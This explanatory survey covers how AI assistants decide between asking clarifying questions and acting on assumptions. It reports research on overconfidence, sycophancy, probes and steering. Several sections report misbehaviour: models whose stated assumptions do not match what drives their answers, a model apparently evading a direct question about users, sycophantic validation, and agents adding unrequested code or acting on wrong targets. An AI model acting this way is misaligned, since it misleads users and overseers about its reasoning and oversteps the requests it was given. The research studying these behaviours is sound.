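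Habituation can distort p as well. LookOut kept learning by watching what its user did. An assistant that treats every unchallenged assumption as correct will become more confident in its assumptions as its user pays less attention. Drawing on interviews with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving. It suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation step for actions that are hard to reverse, which would at least reserve the most intrusive prompts for the cases that need them.

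Even without this feedback, an assistant's probabilities may be badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often it is right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. They measured predictions about success, not about what the user wanted. But suppose the assistant in the worked example were equally wrong about an assumption, believing its probability to be 0.77 when it was 0.22. It would act, which is worth 0.22, when it should wait, which is worth 0.67.

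Overconfidence also undermines any display that appears only when the assistant is unsure. In a later essay, *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Horvitz imagined a graphic that would glow green when the system understood the user, yellow when it was somewhat confused and red when understanding had probably failed. For the aquarium agent, the graphic might well have stayed green throughout. The text "all visitors are state residents" would have given the teacher something to disagree with, however confident the agent was.

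Users also make wrong corrections, as Leth did with Claude. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) studies robot-like agents in simulated households, where users sometimes correct them with false information. The agent weighs checking the facts against asking the user. If users in the worked example change 5% of right assumptions to wrong ones, and each such change ruins the result, the expected value of showing the assumption falls by another 0.04 at p = 0.8. The correction rate needed to make showing worthwhile then rises from 36% to 64%.

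Lastly, the rule takes for granted that the user has a goal to be right or wrong about. The manager who asked about the Henderson account had none yet, so there was no fact for p to describe. In the equation, a rejected first attempt counts only as a mistake, even if it helps someone to make up their mind. (DiscoverLLM, which a later section covers, deals with users in this position.)

### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

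LookOut estimated the probability of a single goal, using a classifier built for that purpose. A general assistant has to estimate p for goals that nobody listed in advance, and judge how much each one matters. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used only prompts to have language models do this. The model assigns probabilities to the user's possible intents, considers possible answers to a question, and estimates how much knowing the answer would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

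In the worked example, a perfect answer at p = 0.5 would raise the expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9. That gain of 0.4 exceeds the question's cost of 0.2, so the system should ask. At p = 0.8 the gain is only 0.16, so the system should act without asking. By the same reasoning, a system should ask more questions when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game and kept the cost of a question the same. Their agent kept asking questions for longer when making the diagnosis. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat the two tasks alike.

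With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, this method scored 5.0 on the two tasks combined, while the best of the simpler strategies scored 3.7, even after tuning. When the penalty was 0.20, the method scored −0.96, worse than an agent that never asked anything, which scored 0. Dong and colleagues gave every question the same penalty, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than a first.

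An agent can also be unsure for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. In a shop with hundreds of similar shirts, it may doubt that it has found the right one even if the request was clear. If it reports a single confidence score, a low score could mean that the task is hard or that the request is incomplete, and only an incomplete request calls for a question. It is worse for the user when the request is incomplete but the agent is confident. For example, an agent that has picked an arbitrary colour may be highly confident that it is buying a shirt of that colour.

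*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has agents report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how sure the agent is that its next action will bring it closer to finishing the task as it understands it. Request uncertainty is how incomplete the request seems. It is 0 if the request settles everything, 0.5 if it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must give this second number and explain it in writing before choosing an action. If the number is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

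Matsnev tested the method on five language models, using online shopping and simulated household tasks. Half of the requests were deliberately incomplete. For example, a shopping request might leave out the colour, and a household request might be just "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued. Two other methods used a single confidence score, and one also kept earlier scores in the agent's history.

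The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests with the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. A perfect score is 1. These are averages over the five models:

| Method | Shopping | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Single score, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.46 | 0.68 |

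Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly helped, but the scores are less impressive than they may look. Because half of the requests were incomplete, an agent that asked every time would score about 0.67. On household tasks, the average agent that scored the two kinds of doubt separately was right about whether to ask 68% of the time. On shopping tasks it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

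Results also differed by model. In shopping, GLM-4.7 asked clarifying questions on 83% of the incomplete requests, and its success rate rose to 19%, from 11% with a single score. GPT-5.1 asked on only one in ten, and its success rate fell from 25% to 14%. Across all the tests, including ones with no deliberately incomplete requests, average success fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent so much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete that they gave little thought to the action itself. They were overconfident about their actions under all three methods.

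Matsnev's threshold is fixed at 0.5, regardless of the stakes or how much a question would inconvenience the user. Raising it to 0.75 reduced the average F1 to 0.29 in shopping and 0.50 on household tasks, while lowering it to 0.25 made little difference. The score determined only whether the agent asked a question or acted silently, but the accompanying written explanation could also be used to show the user an assumption. At a middling score, an agent could turn "the colour is not specified" into the editable line "colour: black" and continue. This would require a separate probability for each assumption, whereas Matsnev's score covers the whole request.

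## Does the intent a model reports match the one it acts on?

If Matsnev's shopping agent displayed "colour: black", the user would expect it to be looking for black shirts, and to switch to blue ones if they changed the line to "blue". But a language model can state a sensible assumption that has little to do with how it reaches its answer. Researchers call a report faithful if it matches what drives the model's behaviour.

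A display is most useful when it faithfully reports a mistaken assumption about the user, because the user can then correct it. An unfaithful report can do harm even when it describes the user accurately. Suppose the aquarium agent had displayed "some children may live out of state" but priced all of them as residents. The teacher would have had nothing to correct, and might have trusted the price more.

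Users also have to correct more of the wrong assumptions they see if the display is unfaithful. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, showing an assumption was worthwhile if users corrected about 36% of the wrong ones. If the display names the assumption behind the answer only two times out of three, they have to correct about 54%, because correcting an assumption the answer didn't rely on changes nothing.

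A system can fill a display in three ways. It can ask the model for its assumptions, use a probe to read them from the model's activations, or have a second model list the choices made in the work.

### Asking the model

Cheng and colleagues asked the model about the user in two ways. In the open-ended version, the model listed its three most likely "mental models" of the user, assigned each a probability, and then wrote its reply. One user had been parking in spaces reserved for groups such as veterans and expectant mothers, and asked if that was so bad. GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.5 to the user being annoyed by the reserved spaces, 0.3 to wanting justification, and 0.2 to rebelling against social norms.

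In the structured version, the model scored a fixed list of nine assumptions from 0 to 1 and explained each score. Five concern kinds of support that psychologists distinguish, such as emotional support or practical help. The other four are that the user wants validation, wants an objective view, is in the right, and knows more about the situation than the model does. Cheng and colleagues added these four because they suspected they were linked to sycophancy.

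In the open-ended assumptions for three collections of messages asking for personal advice, "seeking validation" was the most common word pair. It appeared in 12% to 16% of responses on average, and in more than a quarter of GPT-4o's and Gemini's responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For a sample of general chatbot conversations, the most common pairs were mostly about creative writing.

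The models probably assume too often that users want comfort or reassurance. In the earlier comparison, people expected these far less often from an AI system than from another person (58% against 94%). The gap was smaller for the Reddit posts (54% against 68%). The models gave "validation seeking" an average score above 0.72 on these questions. Because this score isn't a percentage of users, Cheng and colleagues also counted how often a model rated the assumptions linked to sycophancy above the others. By that count, the models still assumed a wish for comfort more often than people expected it from an AI. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned from conversations between people without adjusting for users who are talking to a machine.

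Three annotators rated 90 messages on the same nine assumptions to check whether the scores were reasonable. The measure of agreement was AUC, the chance that the model scores a message the annotators rated high above one they rated low. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The largest models averaged about 0.72, which is decent but leaves plenty of disagreement. They did very well on emotional support (0.90 or above) and poorly on practical help (0.59 to 0.67).

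Models did less well in another test, in which they listed ten possible descriptions of a user and people picked the best of the first, fifth and tenth. In the weaker cases, people chose the description the model ranked highest a little over 40% of the time, when chance would give 33%, and only GPT-4o and Gemini were clearly better than chance. People still rated the description they had picked as fairly accurate. A model can evidently produce many believable descriptions of the same person, so a user who finds a displayed assumption plausible still has little evidence that the model is using it.

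Agreement with annotators has a similar limit, because a model can report the same guess an onlooker would make and still act on something else. The stated assumptions also correlated with the kind of answer that followed, which is more relevant here. The more strongly a model assumed that the user wanted emotional support, the more validating its answer was, with an average correlation of 0.62. The assumption that the user was in the right had a correlation of 0.47 with accepting the user's framing of the problem. But a distressed message could both raise the emotional-support score and prompt a comforting answer, even if the assumption itself had no effect.

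### When asking changes the answer

In these experiments, the model wrote its assumptions and then its answer in a single response. Cheng and colleagues found that this can make the answer more sycophantic than answering directly, though in other cases sycophancy stayed about the same. The increase likely occurs because a model that has just written "the user is seeking reassurance" goes on to write an answer that fits that assumption.

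A display built this way could therefore strengthen an unwanted assumption before users have had a chance to read the line meant to help them catch it. Designers can instead ask for the assumptions in a separate request, so that listing them can't affect the answer. In simulated conversations, Cheng and colleagues found similar trends in the assumptions either way. However, a list from a separate request is only a reconstruction, whereas an assumption the model writes before answering is at least part of the text it answers from.

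The list might do less harm if it were limited to practical matters. An entry like "Visitors: state residents" seems unlikely to make an agent more flattering, though it could make the agent more likely to stick with resident prices. This is a guess, because the experiments covered only assumptions about the user's motives.

In October 2026, a different team asked the same questions of models whose views of their users it had deliberately altered. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on invented articles about how people use AI. One copy's articles described most users as wanting to help others, and another's described most as wanting to exploit others. The team then gave each copy 300 requests for advice.

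The copy with the dark view of users was more likely than the other copies to assume that users wanted validation, and less likely to assume they wanted objectivity. It scored lowest on all three measures of sycophancy, although by Cheng and colleagues' account it should have been the most sycophantic.

The open-ended answers suggest why. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described her as feeling unappreciated and wanting balance in the relationship. The altered copy described her as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". Words for manipulation, deception or taking advantage appeared in 36% of that copy's descriptions and in at most 8% of the other models'. The copy may well have assumed that users wanted validation and tended not to give it. A display of only this test's four scores would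 have shown users the assumed wish for validation but not its suspicion of their motives, which probably mattered more.

Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a game in which they could send up to $10 to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return some of it. When the other player was an AI user with a record of generous returns, both copies predicted getting back about $15 if they sent the full $10. But the copy with the favourable view of users sent about $8.60, and the suspicious copy sent $3.70. Someone who saw only the predictions would have expected both copies to behave the same way. The model made its prediction and its choice in separate requests, as it would with a display that requests the model's assumptions separately.

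### Reading the activations

A probe avoids the model's own account. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the first step is to average the activations at one layer of the network over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the user's message:

average = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Each h is a list of thousands of numbers, and T is the number of tokens. The probe then predicts the score for one assumption, such as "wants emotional support":

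predicted score = v · average + b

Training finds the weights v and the constant b that best reproduce the scores in a set of examples. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the predicted score rises as the activations move in that direction.

Cheng and colleagues trained 63 such probes on two Llama models. Their AUC for telling high scores from low ones on unseen messages was 0.81 to 0.85 with the larger model and 0.72 to 0.81 with the smaller one. Language models wrote the scores that the probes learned to predict, and often a probe read the activations of a different model from the one that wrote its scores. One probe uses Llama's activations to predict what Gemini wrote about the user. Its success shows that Llama's activations contain enough information to work out Gemini's opinion.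 It doesn't show that Llama holds the same opinion, since the probe may just be picking up emotional wording.

TalkTuner, from 2024, was probably the first dashboard to show users the results of probes of this kind. Its probes read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, and the dashboard showed the results beside the conversation. In slides for a talk, Viegas (2024) reports 97% accuracy for the socioeconomic status probe, and raises the same doubt about wording. If someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that they are wealthy, but it may be detecting what the chatbot has inferred about the user or only the associations of "Rolls-Royce".

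The training data make this harder to settle. According to *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the TalkTuner team trained the probes on artificial conversations built from stereotypes. A probe could do well on similar conversations by recognising the stereotype. It might then do worse with a real user who writes in an unexpected way, and that user has the most to gain from an accurate display.

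A probe may correctly read information about the user that the model doesn't use. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, found that a probe could easily separate four age groups, and that its reading changed within a turn or two when a new user took over the conversation. But the model was poor at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it, so a dashboard would have shown an age that made little difference to the answers.

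### Judging the assumption from the work

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce avoid some of these problems by starting from behaviour. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro. It has assumed that the user is French, or at least lives in the eurozone, regardless of what it would say if asked. Choi and colleagues call such an assumption a revealed belief.

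To find one, they add a question whose answer depends on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence. They collect several answers and have a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, pick the attribute that each answer is based on, with "none of the above" as an option. Having a second model read the answers is the third way to fill a display. Sidecar's decision cards, covered in a later section, also come from a second model that reads an agent's work.

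The second model has the advantage of examining what the first one did. If the aquarium agent's notes contain the resident price, the agent has acted on an assumption about residency, even if it would report making no such assumption. The second model still has to recognise the price as a choice, which is difficult if the notes don't mention other prices. It can also misread the work. When Choi and colleagues had stronger models recheck GPT-4.1-mini's judgements, the rechecks sometimes found errors.

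The test question can also create the belief it is supposed to uncover. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. For real conversations, they found only two questions that worked, both about gender and both for the smaller of their two models. A display based on the assistant's actual answer, with no added question, avoids this bias, but many answers are compatible with several assumptions and don't show which one the assistant made.

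Choi and colleagues used revealed beliefs to train a decoder, a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. One could ask it, "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Each attribute needs its own probe, whereas the decoder could often answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) extend this approach in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by training a decoder to predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

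On real conversations, the first decoder matched the smaller model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time and the user's actual gender 61% of the time. The gap is a good sign, because a display should show what the model assumes even when that assumption is wrong. When asked directly, the model gave the user's actual gender 56% of the time.

The difference was much greater with the larger, 70-billion-parameter model. The decoder gave the right gender 47% of the time, while asking the model produced the right answer 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice one. A score of 6% is far worse than guessing, so the model was probably avoiding the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

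Asking often worked well for less sensitive attributes. An agent has no obvious reason to withhold its assumptions about residency or the colour of a shirt, so asking may be good enough for practical matters like these. A user's motives are more sensitive. The models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described "User A" in a data format, but an assistant speaking directly to the user might soften "wants validation" or leave it out.

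### What steering can establish

A stronger test of a probe is to change the activations and see whether the answers change too. This is known as steering. Cheng and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing:

steered h = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. If every token's activations shift by αv, the probe's own prediction changes by α times the sum of the squared weights:

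v · (average + αv) + b = predicted score + α(v · v)

That change in the prediction is simply arithmetic and proves nothing about the model. The evidence comes from what happens to the answers.

Cheng and colleagues tried values of α from −4 to 4. Strengthening the assumptions about comfort and validation made answers more validating, and strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them less so. Steering with probes trained directly on sycophancy also worked, but at worst it cut an automatic judge's score for the answers' general quality by more than half, compared with about 10% for the assumption probes. These results are good evidence that the directions are involved in determining what kind of answer the model gives.

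The steering results are weaker evidence that each direction is labelled correctly. Steering towards "wants an objective view" made the answers more evasive, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated and therefore more direct. If so, the probe may be tracking the tone of the answer more than the model's view of the user. Steering also had little effect on whether models went along with factual errors. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a direction could reflect related features of the language, or that some unidentified factor could be the real cause.

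Their most telling experiment for a display is in the appendix. They steered each model and then asked it for its assumptions again. If the reports were faithful, strengthening an assumption should have raised the score the model reported for it. This happened reliably for 17 of the 27 probes on the larger Llama model, but for only 15 of the 36 on the smaller one. Some of the other probes may have been poor, so not every failure is proof of unfaithful reporting, but the failures are a reason not to rely on a report alone.

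Influence in the other direction looks more dependable. When Cheng and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to assume that the user was, or was not, seeking emotional support, the probe's reading shifted to match. The same held for the other assumptions, except for two probes. This is encouraging for editable assumptions, since most products would pass a user's edit to the model as text, and the result shows that such an edit registers in the activations. The answer may still not change enough, as two people found when they asked Magentic-UI for resident prices.

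TalkTuner let users correct the chatbot's picture of them by changing its activations. Someone who saw that the chatbot had classed them as wealthy could change the setting, and the system would steer the activations to match. This correction doesn't depend on the chatbot following an instruction, but it does depend on finding the right direction in the activations to steer along. Choi and colleagues built one decoder that read a single middle layer of the model and another that read every layer. The two were about equally good at reading user attributes, but when they were used to change those attributes, only the decoder that read every layer had much effect on the model's behaviour. With the single-layer decoder, the reading switched to the new value but the model's behaviour stayed mostly the same. A user of a dashboard built on that decoder would see the correction on screen but get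 much the same answers.

Choi and colleagues also ran a check that did not rely on a direction taken from the decoder. They used a different method to find small groups of neurons that influenced whether the model took a user to be from France, India or South Korea. As they turned up the 14 neurons for France, the model treated users as French more often, and the decoder's reading rose roughly in step, even though it had not been trained on changes of this kind. Of the results here, this is probably the best evidence that a readout can follow what the model is acting on. However, nationality is simpler to represent than what someone wants from a request.

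### What people do with a readout

Most research on showing people a model's activations measures how people respond, not whether the display is faithful. TalkTuner's users reported a better experience and said the chatbot seemed more transparent, as Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn note in *Neural Transparency* (2025). A convincing but wrong display could just as easily give users these impressions.

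Karny and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab studied a related display that shows what a chatbot will be like, whereas an intent model describes what the user is like or wants. They asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half then saw a circular chart predicting its traits, including empathy, honesty and sycophancy, before they talked to it. The system had a direction for each trait, calculated by subtracting the model's average activations when it showed the opposite trait from its average when it showed the trait. The chart displayed how far the instructions pushed the activations along each direction.

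Before seeing any chart, participants predicted the chatbot's traits, and they misjudged 11 of the 15 that the team could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy. The study treated the activation scores as the actual trait levels, so it did not test whether people had misjudged how the chatbot behaved. Some scores were also less reliable than others, and the chart did not show this. Karny and colleagues checked the scores against instructions written to express a trait at five levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits like empathy and toxicity, about 56% for sycophancy, and only 34% for making things up.

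People still rated the chart's helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7, and those who saw it trusted their chatbot more (5.6 against 5.1). The evidence on trust is not very strong, because the change in trust over the conversation didn't differ clearly between the groups. The chart had no detectable effect on what people did. Both groups wrote about 1.6 versions of their instructions and ended up with similar chatbots. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn concludes that transparency alone is not enough.

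Participants may have had little to correct, since most reasonable instructions for a supportive chatbot give an acceptable result. Having only ten minutes may also have limited their corrections. One participant, who had explicitly asked for honesty, did notice from the chart that the chatbot wasn't giving it priority, and then saw it present false information. Still, a display that raises trust without leading to corrections could increase overreliance, especially if its contents are unreliable.

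A second study tested whether people learn more from a display that updates during the conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 people chat with a bot for ten minutes and rate it on six traits. One group saw no chart, another saw a fixed chart, and the third saw one that updated after every message and highlighted the largest shift. Both charts brought people's ratings closer to the activation scores, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the updating chart did better than the fixed one. The charts also reduced overconfidence.

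As in the first study, the right answers were activation scores, the same kind of number the chart displayed, so someone could improve just by remembering the chart. It is also unclear how well the chart would warn of sycophancy. When the team sent the assistant messages designed to bring out empathy, its empathy score rose by 0.66, but messages designed to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The assistant may not have become much more sycophantic, or the measure may have missed the change, and we can't determine which from the scores alone.

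Neither MIT study let people directly correct the model's reading of them. Cheng and colleagues propose a dashboard that would show users the model's assumptions about them during the conversation and let users override them. They leave open how people would react. Someone who reads "you seem to be looking for validation" might correct it because it is wrong, or because it is right and they don't want to admit it. A study of such a dashboard would have to distinguish these two cases.

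## How well do language models choose between asking and assuming?

In Matsnev's shopping test, GPT-5.1 asked about only one in ten incomplete requests, even though its instructions were to look for gaps before acting. Its training is probably part of the reason. Developers commonly train chat models by rewarding replies human raters prefer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this usually means rewarding a complete answer to a single message, as if the message contained everything the model needed.

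Suppose a request has two readings, and the model picks the one the user meant 60% of the time. If the reward depends only on the first reply, guessing earns 0.6 on average, while asking earns almost nothing because the work isn't done yet. If the reward also covered the next reply, asking would earn nearly 1, minus a penalty for the user's extra effort. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes a similar criticism of coding benchmarks, which encourage agents to guess because they give credit only for programs that pass the tests.

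### What happens after an early guess

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how guessing affects the rest of a conversation. The study split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, and a simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours. To be correct, it must later replace that answer with five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and the boy gains only 12.

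Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, which averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. The models' best attempts got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. The models proposed full solutions too early, filled in missing details wrongly, and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts. The same problem could make it less effective for users to correct displayed assumptions, because a correction is also new information that arrives after the model has adopted an interpretation.

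Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always supplied all the information eventually. But the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier and were not told that the requests would be incomplete.

Records of real conversations are consistent with this. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the turns in two collections of chats between people and OpenAI's models. The assistants sought or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, and the users in 6% of theirs. This comparison makes the models look worse than they should, because users and assistants have different jobs. In a third collection, where people played the assistant, they also did so in only 2% of their turns.

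Users' responses are better evidence that the models asked too little. About 18% of users' turns corrected a misunderstanding by the model, compared with 3% when the assistant was a person. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Corrections and rephrased requests tended to recur. In one of the collections, 12% of conversations began with one, and the chance that the user's next turn would be another was 30%. The tasks differed between the collections, which may explain some of the gap between the models and the human assistants.

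Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 real opening messages, only some of which called for a question. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly left 96% of the clear requests alone, but took the right kind of initiative on only 2% of the others.

### Newer models

More recent models still fail to ask most of the questions they should. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, gave four models 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. The models could ask up to five questions before writing the program. The benchmark supplied the answers and had a list of the key questions for each task. With a plain prompt, 59% of the questions GPT-5.5 asked were on the list, but it asked only 15% of the listed questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the largest share, 32%. All four models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might have noticed more gaps with more reasoning.

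Agents that run software systems have a similar weakness. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of tasks based on real incidents, varying how clearly the instruction identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction was vague about it. Signs that a mistake could do more damage had only a weak effect on them, though by Horvitz's rule the agents should have been much more cautious.

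*InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) found that when a requirement was missing, web-building agents tended to write more code, adding features nobody had requested instead of asking about it. This makes a wrong assumption harder to find, since the user has a larger website to look through.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, found that none of the four openly available models they tested asked a question unprompted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instructions told the models to name the user's goals, and replying with a question would have gone against them.

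Stronger models might need to ask less if they became good enough at guessing, but some requests depend on information they don't have. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested how well eight models could predict the next change a user would ask for, using requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT after seeing a first draft or piece of code. Given five tries, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 47% of the time overall and 18% of the time when the request contained information that appeared nowhere in the conversation. One user, for instance, wanted an email to mention that the team's Monday meeting could host a training session. A better model can learn that people often want shorter emails, but it can't work out when a particular team meets.

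Kikuta also trained a filter that hides suggestions unlikely to be right. At one setting, it showed GPT-6.1 Sol's suggestions about 28% of the time and raised their success rate to 62%, but it also hid almost two-thirds of the correct ones.

### Prompting the model to decide

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask when information is missing. One difficulty is that the same agent is also trying to finish the task. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divides the two roles between separate agents. The main agent edits the code, and the second reads the record of that work and decides whether the user needs to supply more information.

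One test used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems reported to open-source software projects, with details removed from the reports. A two-agent system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles solved 69.4% of the problems, while a single agent that could also ask questions solved 61.2%. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary for developers, adds that the model solved 54.8% when it couldn't ask questions and 70.4% when it had the full reports. The two-agent system therefore made up for nearly all of the drop caused by the missing details.

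According to the same summary, the pair asked questions on 69% of the problems, about three each time. It solved 77% of the problems where it asked nothing, almost the same share as an agent that couldn't ask. On the other problems, the success rate works out at about 44% without questions and 66% with them, so the pair mostly asked when it needed to. Kimi K2.6 reached the same overall success rate but averaged 8.7 questions. The user was simulated, and a real person would probably mind answering the extra five or six.

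The second agent also improved the timing, asking most of its questions in the early and middle stages, whereas the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had already built on its guesses. Asking everything at the start isn't a complete solution, because some gaps come to light only once the work is under way, as residency did in the aquarium example. *HiL Bench*, another benchmark for agents, includes gaps of this kind.

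### Comparing possible programs

Another approach is to look for choices that would change the result. Suppose a developer tells an agent, "Remove the duplicate customers from this file." Ana appears twice with the same email address, first with her old home address in Lisbon and later with her new one in Porto. The instruction doesn't specify which record to keep. pandas, a popular Python data library, keeps the first one by default, so an agent could easily keep the outdated Lisbon address.

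The program would run without errors and leave a file with no duplicates, which is task-valid but useless for posting anything to Ana. If the developer notices straight away, they can fix the problem by changing one setting. If the agent has overwritten the file and the company has sent out parcels, someone has to restore a backup and trace the parcels. Given this instruction, the agent should ask a short question: "When two records share an email address, should I keep the older or the newer one?"

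ClarifyGPT, a method from 2024, tries to find such questions by having a model write several programs from the same request and running them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, it asks about the difference. But if every program uses the pandas default, they all agree on Lisbon and ClarifyGPT doesn't ask a question. A bug in one program can also trigger a needless question about a clear request.

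CONTRA starts from the questions instead of the programs:

1. The model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It continues until two rounds in a row produce nothing new or it reaches a limit.
2. It discards questions that don't concern what the program must do and questions that the request already answers. To discard a question as answered, it must cite the words that answer it.
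3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that follow the first answer and three that follow the second, then runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different results on at least one input. A result counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree on it, which reduces the influence of a single bug.
5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, reconsidering the rest after each reply, and stops after five at most.

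The test in the fourth step can be written as:

keep question q if, for some input x, output_A(x) ≠ output_B(x)

For Ana, the programs that keep the older record return Lisbon and the others return Porto, so the question is kept. A question about whether to sort the file before removing duplicates might be dropped if the results are the same either way.

The table gives averages over the four models. Precision is the share of a method's questions that were on the benchmark's list, and recall is the share of the listed questions that the method asked.

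| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42% | 19% | 0.25 |
| Separate agent, as in *Ask or Assume?* | 33% | 24% | 0.27 |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% | 0.20 |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 0.41 |

CONTRA is clearly better, but it still misses more than 60% of the key questions. The models apparently have more trouble telling which questions matter than coming up with them. In the first step, they produced most of the listed questions within about four rounds, along with many others that weren't on the list. ClarEval provides similar evidence. Its agents are supposed to respond to a vague instruction with questions, and the first replies of OpenAI's GPT-5-Coder covered 87% of what the agent needed to find out.

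The separate agent did much worse here than its results on SWE-bench Verified would suggest. An agent can fix a bug in SWE-bench Verified after asking one good question, but its score on CONTRA's benchmark drops for each listed question it leaves out. Any question outside the list also counts as unnecessary, even if a developer might have been glad to answer it.

Fang and colleagues also tested Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3.8-27B instead of Claude. Claude Code scored an F1 of 0.10, against 0.20 for CONTRA with the same model. Claude Code has a tool for asking questions, but evidently that isn't enough to make a model use it well. Claude itself might do better.

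### Training models to ask

CONTRA has to write and run six programs for every question that gets past its first checks, which is slow. Training could give a model the same judgement without this extra work, if there is a good way to score a question.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, began by finding out which missing information did the most damage. They removed different kinds of detail from SWE-bench Verified problems, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other details of the failure seemed to matter most, though the uncertainty was too large to establish a firm ranking. They then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write questions that score well on four measures:

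- non-redundancy = 1 − (questions the request already answers ÷ all questions)
- diversity = 1 − (questions that resemble each other or are generic ÷ all questions)
- answerability = questions the user could answer ÷ all questions
- relevance = average importance of the information the questions ask for

The final reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions must pass each check before it reaches the next, because otherwise the model could, for example, score well on answerability by asking for information the user has just given.

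GPT-5 played the user and took its answers from the full problem report. A separate agent then used those answers to try to solve 250 problems.

| Who wrote the questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three problems, so their results are best treated as equal. Its advantage is that it asks two fewer questions per problem and uses a much smaller model.

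When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than when the agent asked nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text. They may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small to explain such a large drop in success. Users could answer only a little over a third of the questions CLARITI asked, even after it was trained. A person would have to read the rest and work out that they couldn't answer them.

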